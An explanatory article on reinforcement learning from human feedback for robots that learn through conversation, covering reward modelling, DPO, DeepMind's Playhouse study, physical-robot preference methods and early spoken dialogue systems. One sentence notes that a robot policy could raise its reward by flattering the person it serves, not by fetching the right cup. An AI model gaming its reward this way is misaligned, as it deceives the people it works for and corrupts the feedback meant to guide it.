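# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for robots that learn while talking with people

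## What does it mean for a robot to learn while talking with people?

People who talk with a robot may praise it, object to what it does, correct it, or say what they would have preferred. A robot that learns from conversation uses these remarks to change how it behaves later. Research on such robots draws on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. It also draws on decades of work on spoken dialogue systems, which are programs that carry out tasks by talking with people. More recently, it has drawn on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.

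Cuayáhuitl (2015), in *Robot Learning from Verbal Interaction*, defined a learning conversational robot as an entity which "improves its performance over time through verbally interacting" with people or other machines to carry out physical or non-physical tasks in a real or virtual world. This definition includes a robot that learns to ask better questions as well as one that learns better ways to move its arm, but excludes a robot with hand-written behaviour, however well it talks.

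A person asks a kitchen robot for a cup. There is a red cup and a blue one on the shelf. The robot reaches for the red one, and the person says, "No, not that one, the blue one."

### The cup as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning treats a scene like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, write as five elements, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

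- S is the set of possible states. A state is the situation at one moment: where the cups stand, where the arm is, what the person has said.
- A is the set of actions. These can be small (turn this joint by two degrees) or large (pick up the red cup). For a robot that talks, "Which one do you mean?" is an action too.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A cup may slip.
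- R is the reward function, which attaches a number to each step.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain whatever still matters from the past, including what somebody said ten seconds ago. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run from the request to the handover. Learning means adjusting the policy to maximize the discounted reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₖ is the reward k steps from now.

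An example with invented numbers shows when the robot should ask. Suppose the only reward is 1, for delivering the right cup, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A correct reach delivers the cup five steps from now, which is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A wrong reach takes four more steps, because the person has to object and the arm has to turn back, so it is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Asking first adds one step but removes the doubt, so it is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If the person is equally likely to want either of two cups, guessing averages 0.49 and asking is better. Guessing is better only when the robot is more than about 71 per cent sure. The robot doesn't need a separate rule telling it to ask when in doubt, because this behaviour follows from the reward and the discount.

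A plain MDP falls short in this example because the robot cannot observe which cup the person has in mind. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the robot keeps track of the probability that each cup is the intended one and updates these probabilities with everything it hears.

To learn what its actions are worth, the robot has to try some that don't currently look best. This is called exploration. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability ε, pick the best-looking action otherwise, and shrink ε over time. Random actions do little harm in a computer game, but in a kitchen the robot might reach for a random cup while somebody waits. Akalin and Loutfi point out that learning live with people takes long enough to bore or tire them and to wear out the hardware. Practice in simulation is much faster, but it requires simulating how people behave, which is hard.

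A more basic difficulty is where the reward comes from, since no sensor in the kitchen detects whether the person got the cup they wanted. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, writing down a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. RLHF avoids this by learning an estimate of the reward from human judgements, which people already express when they talk with a robot.

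### Doing as told, and learning from it

Suppose the robot hears the objection, puts the red cup back and hands over the blue one. It has followed an instruction. If the same person asks for a cup the next morning and the arm goes to the red one again, the robot has learned nothing. For learning to have happened, something must outlast the exchange and alter later behaviour: new parameters in the policy, a revised estimate of the reward, or perhaps just a stored note. (What the note should contain is not obvious. Maybe this person always drinks from the blue cup. Maybe the red one was dirty.)

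By the end of 2026, robots are fairly good at following instructions. In July, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presented a Google DeepMind system that combines two models. A reasoning model talks with people and plans tasks lasting several minutes, while a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and worded instructions into movement. When asked to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid robot walks to the table, picks up the can and places it there, though Parada concedes that movement speed still has to improve. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* describes a robot that can explain its approach while it acts, and that users can redirect without technical language. In November, Parada (2026) introduced a successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describing it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. Schaeff,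 in *Build a Talking Robot with Gemini Live and Reachy Mini*, explains how to set up a small desk robot that listens and speaks at the same time while it moves its head and antennas. Household work is harder for robots. The company 1X takes preorders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid that answers questions through a built-in language model, but Fortune (2026) reported in February that it sometimes falls over and needs a lot of human help. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, found that it still could not work autonomously and reliably enough for everyday chores.

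A robot that can be redirected does not necessarily learn from it. Google's *Robotics with streaming*, a guide for developers who use the reasoning model, describes a session that stays open for the whole task and receives audio, text and at most one camera frame per second. The model returns text, which a separate program turns into speech, and calls functions that trigger the robot's physical actions. Words such as "the blue one" stay in the session and can affect later choices, so within one task the robot may behave as if it had learned. But nothing in this process changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and the correction is lost when the session closes unless the developer has saved it. Parada does describe adaptation to new two-armed robot bodies within a few hours, but this comes from training on examples, typically fewer than 200, rather than from conversation.

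### What one sentence can carry

Metz and colleagues call feedback explicit when a person gives it consciously and a reward model can use it directly. Implicit feedback is information that people communicate without directing it at the robot, such as facial expressions, and the robot has to process it indirectly. Speech can be explicit feedback, as when a person tells the robot "No, the blue one", or implicit, as when they mutter "It's done it again" to someone else in the room. Implicit signals require no effort from the person, but Akalin and Loutfi note that they tend not to change suddenly, which affects how long a robot needs to learn from them.

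Explicit teaching comes in several forms. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, identify four main ones in the literature, each with its own strengths and weaknesses:

| Signal | In the kitchen | Good for | Weak because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person guides the robot's arm to the blue cup | Complex tasks; gives a concrete example | It covers few situations, and the teacher must be able to do the task |
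| Correction | "The blue one" | Small adjustments to what the robot already does | The teacher must spot the error and put it into words |
| Evaluation | "Good", or just "no" | Quick judgements; combines easily with trial and error | It gives no hint of what to do instead, and people are inconsistent |
| Ranking | "That was gentler than last time" | Preferences that nobody can put a number on | It gives no absolute measure, and many comparisons take a long time |

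Demonstration and correction both convey what to do in a given situation. They differ mostly in timing, since a correction responds to something the robot has just done, while a teacher can demonstrate before the robot has moved. Ranking can fail, even though it sounds like the least demanding of the four. Baraka and colleagues give the example of someone who tries two gaits in an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the legs to walk, and finds both uncomfortable. The wearer can hardly say which is better, and there is no true measure of comfort to check the answer against.

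The table separates the signals more neatly than people do when they speak. In "No, not that one, the blue one", the "no" is an evaluation. "Not that one" places the fault in the choice of cup rather than in the speed of the arm or the grip. "The blue one" is a correction. Together, the words also rank blue above red, which resembles the preference pairs that RLHF uses, except that the person has seen only one of the two reaches. The whole sentence is also a new instruction, which the robot should carry out now. Baraka and colleagues note that natural language can cover more than one of their categories at once. Metz and colleagues see this as a reason to look beyond comparisons of two outputs, which are the main form of feedback in current RLHF practice and which they consider very limited.

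How the robot interprets the sentence matters because some parts carry much more information than others. Suppose there are eight cups on a shelf, only one of them blue, and the robot starts with no idea which one the person wants. Identifying the right cup takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. A bare "no" after the first reach rules out one cup and supplies log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits, while "the blue one" supplies all three. A learning method that converts everything it hears into plus one or minus one discards most of that information. Akalin and Loutfi make a similar distinction between feedback used as a reward, which rates the robot's last action, and feedback used as guidance, which specifies what to do. Using the fuller meaning depends on the robot understanding the words, and on "blue" meaning the same cup to both parties.

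### During the conversation or afterwards

A robot can learn from a person's objection during the conversation, so that it gets the next request right. Or it can store the audio, the camera images and its own movements, and developers can train the policy on those logs later. Live learning lets the person see whether the robot learned the right thing and correct it if not, but a misheard word also affects the policy immediately. Training on logs gives developers time to check the data, discard the bad parts and combine data from many households. But the logs only contain people's reactions to what the old policy did. If the robot never asked "Which one?", the logs contain no answer to that question for later training to use.

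Cuayáhuitl's survey gives an idea of how far the field had come by 2015. It compares twelve physical robots that learned to acquire or use verbal skills. Ten of them took speech as input. Four used reinforcement learning:

- Florence, an assistant in a nursing home, and SmartWheeler, a robotic wheelchair, both used POMDPs to cope with uncertainty about what the user meant.
- James, a robot bartender, used an MDP to deal with several customers at once.
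- A small humanoid called Nao used a version of the MDP built for larger problems to play quiz games.

In all four cases, the method shaped the dialogue policy, the part of the system that decides what to say or ask next. Florence's available actions also included driving to the kitchen or the bedroom. Seven of the twelve robots used supervised learning, which needs examples labeled with the right answer.

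Eight of the twelve robots met recruited participants in their evaluations, but by Cuayáhuitl's count, none was evaluated in a noisy or crowded place. Cuayáhuitl calls the yes-or-no entries rough indicators and the robots representative, so this is not a census, and one robot, which gave directions inside a building, comes from a paper with "in-the-wild experiences" in its title. Still, the robots generally trained in simulation or under controlled conditions. Only three allowed flexible interaction. The rest mostly kept to rigid turns and a fixed course of dialogue, which leaves little room for a person to interrupt with "No, not that one" while the arm is still moving. The survey's comparison has no entry for whether a robot learned during its conversations or between them.

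Baraka and colleagues define human-interactive robot learning by four conditions: at least one robot interacts with at least one human; the robot's performance on some task improves over time because of that interaction; what the human does or communicates influences the robot's behaviour; and what the robot does or communicates influences the human's input. They give the example of a robot that uses a sentiment classifier, a program that labels speech as pleased or displeased. The robot meets the definition if it trains the classifier during the interaction, using people's responses to its actions, but not if it only runs a finished classifier while talking with them.

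The fourth condition matters most here. The kitchen robot meets it, since the person says "No" because of where the arm is going, and would say something else if the robot held up the red cup and asked. A dataset completed last year cannot meet it. Overnight training on the household's own conversations is harder to classify. The definition allows learning "as a result of" an interaction, which would include it, but elsewhere the same authors describe people and robots interacting during the learning process.

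Baraka and colleagues draw this boundary because they worry that enthusiasm for massive pre-collected datasets and for foundation models, large models trained on broad data to serve many purposes, is pushing interactive learning aside in favour of an arrangement where humans demonstrate and robots learn in isolation. This is the judgement of people who work in the field, formed over three workshops. They say plainly that they did not survey the literature systematically, so their judgement does not establish how much work is being displaced. Large models also help robots learn interactively. They are a big part of why a robot can make sense of "the blue one" at all, and Baraka and colleagues link the growth of research on natural-language feedback to the arrival of large language models.

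The argument behind the worry is stronger than the evidence for the trend. Baraka and colleagues assume that pre-training will never be enough for a robot among people, because the robot will meet situations its data did not cover and will always need adjusting to its users' preferences. Metz and colleagues describe a similar case, a household robot that arrives already trained but still has to learn where its new owners keep things and which of its habits they dislike. Such a robot would get better at grasping cups with more data from other kitchens, but it could not learn from that data which cup a particular owner wants.

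## How does RLHF work, and which of its assumptions fail for a talking robot?

RLHF turns people's judgements into a policy in three steps. First, developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which is better. Next, they fit a reward model to the answers to predict how people would judge outputs nobody has looked at. Finally, they train the policy to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. In 2017, before the method became standard for chatbots, Christiano and colleagues trained policies from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour.

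### Fitting a reward model to choices

Suppose a chatbot writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model is a neural network that takes in the prompt and one answer and returns a number, r. Fitting it requires a formula that connects these numbers with people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, write like this:

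P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to B about 69 per cent of the time.

Training minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.37. If the person chose B, it is 1.17, and training adjusts the two rewards more strongly, in the opposite direction. After many such corrections, the rewards predict people's choices about as well as the network allows.

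The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69 per cent, so the model ranks answers but has no zero point that marks an answer as good enough. The formula also treats the remaining 31 per cent as noise, and does not distinguish one person who wavers between A and B from a crowd in which 31 people out of 100 firmly want B.

### Training the policy without letting it drift

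Next, developers train the policy π to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the new policy produces. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the starting model found unlikely. The number β sets the price of drifting.

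The penalty exists because people have only judged outputs roughly like those the starting model produces. The reward model's scores are unreliable for very different outputs, and a policy trained to maximize reward will find the ones whose scores are much too high.

The best policy chooses each of the two answers with a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If the starting model was equally likely to give A and B, and β is 1, the trained policy gives A 69 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives A more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the starting model gave A only 10 per cent of the time, training with β at 1 raises that only to 20 per cent, even though people prefer A.

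Christiano and colleagues' method trains the policy by trial and error. The policy produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy. Torne and colleagues note that this works for language models and simulated robots, which can easily make new attempts, but that PPO needs too many attempts for a physical robot.

### How DPO removes the reward model

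Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, describe the two-stage procedure as slow and unstable in practice, and DPO as a single-step alternative. The derivation starts from the best policy described above, now written for a situation x:

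1. The best policy is π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over every possible output, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The policy therefore already contains a reward, apart from the term with Z(x).
3. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because there are far too many possible outputs. But the Bradley–Terry formula only needs the difference between two rewards. Since A and B both respond to the same x, both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels.
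4. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the starting model: −log σ(β log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x))), where A is the preferred output.

Developers can minimize this loss directly on stored pairs. At the start, π equals π₀, so the predicted preference for A over B is 50 per cent. With β at 1, it reaches 69 per cent once training has multiplied the odds of A against B by about 2.2. The loss still penalizes drift, through β and the comparison with π₀.

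The cancellation in step 3 fails if A and B respond to different situations. A chatbot developer gets two responses to one situation by running the same prompt twice. A robot can't do this once it has moved the cup, because the situation has changed.

### Testing the assumptions in the kitchen

RLHF for chatbots depends on several conditions that text makes easy to meet:

- People can compare two answers to the same situation.
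- Bad outputs do no harm, because a rater reads them and moves on.
- The judges stand outside the conversation, and their verdicts don't change its course.
- Judgements come in large batches.
- The judges are interchangeable, so one reward model can learn from all of them.

When the kitchen robot reached for the red cup, the person said "No, not that one, the blue one." To make a preference pair, somebody would have to restore the scene and let the arm reach for the blue cup instead. It is hard to collect a good and a bad action under the same observation, which Xia and colleagues call the problem of irreversible interaction. It can be done with enough effort. *RoboArena* (2025) reports more than 600 pairwise trials on physical robots, in which evaluators chose a task and ran two policies on it without knowing which was which. But those trials were meant to rank seven policies, not train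 them, and the evaluators had set time aside for the work. In a conversation, putting the cups back isn't enough, because the person remembers the first attempt.

A robot's utterances are easier to pair for comparison than its actions, and preference training has also been used on speech models. The robot could generate both "Which one?" and "The red one?" for the same moment, and a rater could compare them on a screen. But the person talking with the robot would hear and answer only one of them.

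Harm is a more obvious problem. A reward model learns what is bad from bad examples, and someone has to be near the robot when it produces them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, warn that learning from preferences online may expose users or hardware to unsafe behaviour while the robot is still exploring. *HIL-UMI* (2026) describes one way to avoid this. A person demonstrates the task while the current policy predicts, from the same observations, what it would have done, and no robot carries out the predictions. This removes the danger and the cost of running a robot, but also the conversation, because the robot makes no movements for a person to object to.

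In the kitchen, the person judging the robot is also the one waiting for the cup. Metz and colleagues treat feedback as dependent on that person's state, including what they know and how exhausted they are. The person's words can also be instructions, which makes it hard to tell when they are judgements. Hayes and Marge (2020), in *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks*, met this difficulty in planning a simulated robot that would explore buildings on spoken orders. Spoken corrections were to count as negative reward and acceptance as positive. But if someone says "Go to the room in front of you" and then tells the robot to turn towards an object, the second order could be a correction or simply the next step. Hayes and Marge restricted users to unambiguous phrases such as "No, robot do X", and they reported a plan rather than results. The robot can also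 influence the person by talking to them, so a policy can raise its reward by flattering the person instead of fetching the right cup.

RLHF needs large batches of judgements because each comparison carries little information. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık points out that a robot may therefore need many more rounds of interaction than ordinary users will put up with. Even the small experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) had a budget of 400 queries. Five volunteers compared animations of a simulated robot opening a window and pressed an arrow key to choose, and the robot learned between rounds of 20 queries. A household that produced ten usable judgements a day would need 40 days to reach 400, and by then the early ones would be about a policy the robot no longer used. Bıyık also notes that people's preferences change over time. The robot can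 learn from fewer questions if it asks the one whose answer should reveal most about the reward, and Bıyık's group reports that this gives a tenfold gain in data efficiency over earlier methods, but in a kitchen each question still interrupts someone.

The last assumption is that judges are interchangeable. Suppose two people share the kitchen and give equally many judgements, but one always wants the blue cup and the other always wants the red one. A reward model that doesn't take the speaker as an input is trained on data in which blue wins half the time, so it gives both cups the same reward. The robot learns that the choice of cup doesn't matter, even though it matters to both people. If the judgements were split 69 to 31 instead, a robot trained with a weak drift penalty would give nearly everyone the majority's cup.

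Kim and colleagues look for a compromise between one policy for everybody and one policy per person. Their method sorts users into a few groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model and a policy for each group. They tested it on recorded movements of four simulated walking and running robots, with "good" or "bad" labels instead of speech. When labels were few and noisy, it did better than both a single shared policy and separate policies for each user, which had too little data. The comparison is less relevant to a home with two or three people, where recognising the speaker might solve much of the problem. But it does show a drawback of full personalisation, which leaves fewer judgements for learning each person's preferences.

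### DeepMind's trial in a simulated house

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) probably comes closest to testing RLHF on an agent that both talks and acts. The agent was trained in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where two players control avatars, introduced in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). The setter gives instructions or asks questions, and the solver carries them out or answers. The dialogue reaches the agent as text. The agent first learned to play the solver by imitating people, and people then played the setter with it in five-minute sessions.

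Raters later browsed recordings of the sessions and marked moments when the solver had made progress towards the goal or moved away from it. They gave a positive mark for picking up the right object, for example, and a negative one for wandering into the wrong room. They also marked what the solver said. If the setter said "Put the ball in the box" and the solver asked whether to take the white or the red one, the guidelines called for a positive mark. The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

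Abramson and colleagues had given up on comparing whole sessions, because two open-ended sessions are too different, and sessions that start out identical soon diverge. They compared moments within one session instead. Their reward model assigns a value U to everything that has happened up to a given moment. For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, the marks in between determine the training:

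- If all the marks are positive, the later moment counts as preferred, and the loss is −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)).
- If all of them are negative, the earlier moment counts as preferred, and the two values swap places in the formula.
- If the marks are mixed, training skips the pair.
- If there are no marks, a penalty pulls the two values together.

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to two moments instead of two answers. If U is 0.4 before the agent picks up the right cup and 1.2 afterwards, the model predicts a 69 per cent probability that a person would prefer the later moment. The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, so its rewards between those two moments add up to 0.8.

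The team trained the agent on replayed sessions because most existing algorithms were too unstable and needed too much data for live training. They rebuilt the house as it had been at the start of a recorded session and replayed the human setter's behaviour while the agent acted freely. The raters rewarded the agent for asking clarifying questions, such as which ball to take, but a replayed setter can't answer, so the agent had little chance to learn when a question is worth asking. To limit drift, the team kept training the agent to imitate people alongside the reinforcement learning and added a KL penalty, which was necessary only for the part of the policy that decides when to speak.

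In live sessions with new instructions, people judged the trained agent successful 89 per cent of the time. The paper gives this as 92 per cent of the human success rate in one place and 93 per cent in another. The agent did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone, and succeeded about twice as often on a scripted test of placing one object next to another. It also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters. The most useful comparison may be with an agent trained on hand-written rewards for six scripted tasks, which did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions from people, so learning the reward from human judgements made a difference. The gains were smaller for language than for movement, which is a drawback for a robot that learns by talking.

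The team also tested whether they could repeat the process. They collected 55,000 episodes in which people asked the agent to build towers, trained it on the marks, collected another 66,000 episodes with the improved agent, and trained again. The agent got better each time, and after the second round it scored higher than people on this task.

The study did not need two answers to the same situation, but it relied on all the other conditions that chatbots easily meet. The house was simulated, so clumsy behaviour broke nothing. The people in the conversation gave instructions, but the marks that trained the reward model came from outside raters who watched afterwards. At ten judgements a day, one household would need about 1,400 years to produce as many marks. The marks from all raters went into a single reward model, which is easier to defend here than in the two-cup kitchen because the raters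 were judging progress towards a stated goal rather than their own taste. Abramson and colleagues also raise the concern that people tend to judge what has just happened, so an agent may avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

### Human preferences on physical robots

Work on physical robots has mostly dealt with the missing pairs and the shortage of judgements rather than conversation. Such work is still unusual. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, describes supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as the default final step in training a VLA model, and says reinforcement learning from deployment has only recently become practical at scale.

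Xia and colleagues get their judgements from takeovers, in which a person watching the robot takes control with a hand-held device when it is about to fail. Training happens afterwards and treats the person's actions as desirable and the robot's last ten actions before the takeover as undesirable. The actions don't come in pairs, so training compares each one with the policy's average drift from the starting model, making desirable actions more likely than that average and undesirable ones less likely. Movements also raise a problem that words don't, because OpenVLA, the VLA model in this study, divides continuous movements into tokens, and a token that is wrong by a millimetre counts as just as wrong as one that is far off. The method therefore weights examples by how far the predicted movement is from the recorded one.

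In simulation, Xia and colleagues also tried ordinary DPO, creating the missing half of each preference pair by adding random noise to the robot's predicted actions. Average success over four tasks fell from 40.5 to 37 per cent, while their own method reached 48, so artificial mistakes seem to be a poor substitute for real ones. On a physical arm that had to fit a square onto a stick, training on 20 episodes with takeovers raised success from 65 to 85 per cent. The exact size of this gain is uncertain because it amounts to four more successes in 20 trials, but success also rose from 25 to 55 per cent when the stick was moved.

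Xia and colleagues consider paired trajectories, meaning whole attempts compared under the same conditions, infeasible in the real world. This seems too strong. *GRAPE* (2024) trains OpenVLA on preferences between whole trajectories and includes tests in real environments. Torne and colleagues have people compare videos of full attempts on a physical arm, even though the objects start in different places. They found a different weakness in the usual procedure, in which raters choose the attempt that is better overall. That choice is hard if, for example, a robot puts toast on a plate with its fingers instead of the spatula in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and uses the spatula but drops the toast in another. Their raters instead compare attempts separately on speed, hygiene, smoothness and so on, and for some tasks they type in their own criteria. For the toast task, they came up with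 41 different labels.

The reward model takes the name of a criterion as an input and returns a score for it. Instead of using PPO, Torne and colleagues put each recorded attempt's scores into the VLA model's text prompt and train the model to reproduce the attempt, so that it learns, for example, what good and bad hygiene look like. After training, they put high scores in the prompt. With between 239 and 325 compared pairs per task, the arm succeeded in 75 per cent of trials on average, against 33 or 34 per cent with a single overall preference. One of the four tasks favours the method by design, because the robot has to aim for whichever bowl the prompt names, and a single score can't express that. Without this task, the averages are 73 and 39 per cent. Raters clicked their choices after the attempts, between rounds of training, and nobody spoke to the robot. The result is still relevant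 to speech, because a remark such as "too fast" includes the criterion, which a bare preference leaves out.

For some skills, a single judge may be enough. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had one expert rate recordings of a physical robot arm peeling, with a thickness category for every half-second and an overall score for each peel. They fitted the reward model directly to these ratings rather than to pairwise comparisons, then trained a small correction to the arm's movements, giving more weight to highly rated moments. They report improvements of up to 40 per cent using 50 to 200 recorded peels. However, each performance comparison used only five trials, and relying on one expert's fixed standard avoids disagreement between judges but doesn't show how to handle it.

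Another response to the shortage of judgements is to generate them automatically. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a general reward model for robots on more than a million recorded trajectories, using comparisons that required no additional human labelling. The comparisons rank a successful attempt above a failed one, an attempt at the requested task above an attempt at another task, and a video played forwards above one that is partly rewound. In the paper's experiments, robots that learned with this reward model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative. A model like this could detect that the kitchen robot has dropped the cup, but its comparisons are all about completing the task, so they contain no information about which cup a particular person likes.

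Stating a preference in words doesn't yet ensure that a robot will follow it either. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation by adding a written preference to the instruction, such as putting a mug down with its handle facing outward. Current VLA models struggled to comply without further training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations enabled them to learn individual preferences, but combining preferences and handling conflicts between them remained difficult. The benchmark leaves out preferences that a robot would have to infer from earlier interactions, such as when its owner prefers the blue cup but has only ever objected to the red one.

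## How did earlier spoken dialogue systems learn what to say?

Around 2000, researchers began applying reinforcement learning to telephone systems that looked up flights or things to do. Like the kitchen robot, these systems had to choose whether to ask for more information, check what they had heard, or go ahead.

### Deciding with a noisy microphone

Asking a caller to confirm details makes a booking more reliable but the call longer, so the reward has to weigh reliability against length. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) describes an example system that earns 10 points for printing the right ticket, loses 10 for printing the wrong one, and loses 1 for every question. Another common scheme gives −1 per turn and +20 for success. The difference between right and wrong outcomes is 20 points in both schemes, so they lead to the same behaviour in a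 dialogue that ends with one ticket or one cup.

Williams put the error rate of speech recognition at 20 to 30 per cent for all but trivial tasks. In commercial systems at AT&T, the recogniser got 92 per cent of answers to yes-or-no questions right, but only 78 per cent of place names. A single error could make the rest of a call go wrong. One travel system asked for a caller's name, misrecognised it as "Athens in Akron", and then asked whether the caller meant the Athens in Georgia or the one in Greece.

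Because of such errors, the dialogue is a POMDP. The system updates its belief b(g), the probability that the person's goal is g, by Bayes' rule:

b′(g) = P(heard | g) × b(g) / Σ P(heard | g′) × b(g′)

The denominator sums over all possible goals. Williams's full version also tracks the person's actual words and the dialogue history, and allows the goal to change.

Suppose a person is equally likely to want a red cup or a blue one, and says "the blue one" while the tap is running. In this invented example, the recogniser returns "blue" 70 per cent of the time when the person says blue and 30 per cent of the time when they say red. If it returns "blue", multiplying each probability by the 0.5 chance of that cup gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for blue and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for red. Dividing 0.35 by the sum of the two gives a belief of 70 per cent that the person wants the blue cup.

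With Williams's rewards, reaching for the blue cup now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the robot instead asks "The blue one?", recognises the yes or no correctly 90 per cent of the time and acts on the answer, it brings the right cup with a probability of 0.9. That is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7, so it should ask. Reaching straight away is better than asking once only if the robot is more than 85 per cent sure of the cup. In the earlier cup example, 71 per cent was enough because a wrong reach only wasted time. A "yes" raises the belief in blue to 95 per cent, so the robot can act. A "no" raises the belief in red only to 79 per cent, because the first "blue" still counts against it, so the robot should ask again.

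The MDP systems in Williams's comparison can't combine evidence this way because they keep only one hypothesis, which they update whenever the recogniser returns something new. If it returned "blue" and then "red", an MDP robot would choose the red cup, while a POMDP robot's belief would return to 50:50. In a simulated booking task with three cities, the POMDP earned more reward than the MDP, and the difference grew as recognition got worse. But a POMDP policy has to cover every possible belief rather than every state, and even this simple task had 1,944 states.

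### NJFun learns from real calls

Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) used a simpler method in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, learning an MDP policy from people. Their telephone system, NJFun, helped callers find things to do in New Jersey based on an activity, a place and a time of day.

The designers summarised each moment of a call in seven features, such as the speech recogniser's confidence score and the number of times NJFun had already asked. This gave 62 states. In 42 of them, NJFun could choose between two actions. Depending on the state, it chose between an open and a more restrictive question, or between confirming and moving on. The designers fixed everything else by hand, but the 42 two-way choices still allowed 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, policies.

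For training, 54 AT&T employees phoned NJFun with assigned tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. NJFun picked between the two options at random. This is exploration at its crudest, but callers could put up with it because the designers had allowed only options that made sense. The 311 calls showed how often each action led from one state to another, and from these frequencies the team estimated the probabilities P(s′|s,a). They then solved this equation by repeated calculation:

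Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and the best actions afterwards. The learned policy takes the action with the higher Q. The reward came at the end of a call and was 1 if NJFun had searched for exactly what the task specified and −1 otherwise. The team used no discount (γ = 1). Because they had assigned the tasks, they could judge success from the logs instead of relying on callers' opinions. Callers also said "good", "so-so" or "bad" at the end, but the team didn't use these responses for learning.

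The learned policy opens with "How may I help you?" and becomes more restrictive if it has to ask again. It mostly confirms when the recogniser's confidence is low, but the point at which it stops confirming differs between activity, place and time. The team tested it in 124 calls from 21 other employees:

| Measure | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
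| Completed, each caller's first two tasks | 66% | 55% | below 0.3 |
| Completed, each caller's last four tasks | 46% | 69% | below 0.001 |
| Rating on a web form (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |

The overall gain narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, although the gain on a more lenient measure of completion was significant. Callers didn't rate the improved system any higher. Newcomers may have done worse with it, perhaps because most of the training calls came from people who had already used NJFun a few times.

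Random choice is also a weak baseline. Singh and colleagues estimated how well five fixed policies would have done by using the training calls that happened to follow each one, which left only 5 to 15 calls per policy. The learned policy appeared to do better than most of them, but not significantly better than a simple rule of asking open questions and always confirming.

### Practising on simulated people

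NJFun could learn from only 311 calls because its designers had reduced dialogue to 62 states. A robot that serves several people has far more. For James, a robot bartender with a policy for choosing which customer to deal with, Keizer, Foster and colleagues (2013) counted 1,296 states for up to two customers and 46,656 for up to three in *Training and evaluation of an MDP model for social multi-user human-robot interaction*. James needed about 10,000 practice sessions to outperform hand-written policies, too many to run with real customers. Young (2000) had already concluded in *Probabilistic Methods in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that practical use of these methods would depend on simulating users.

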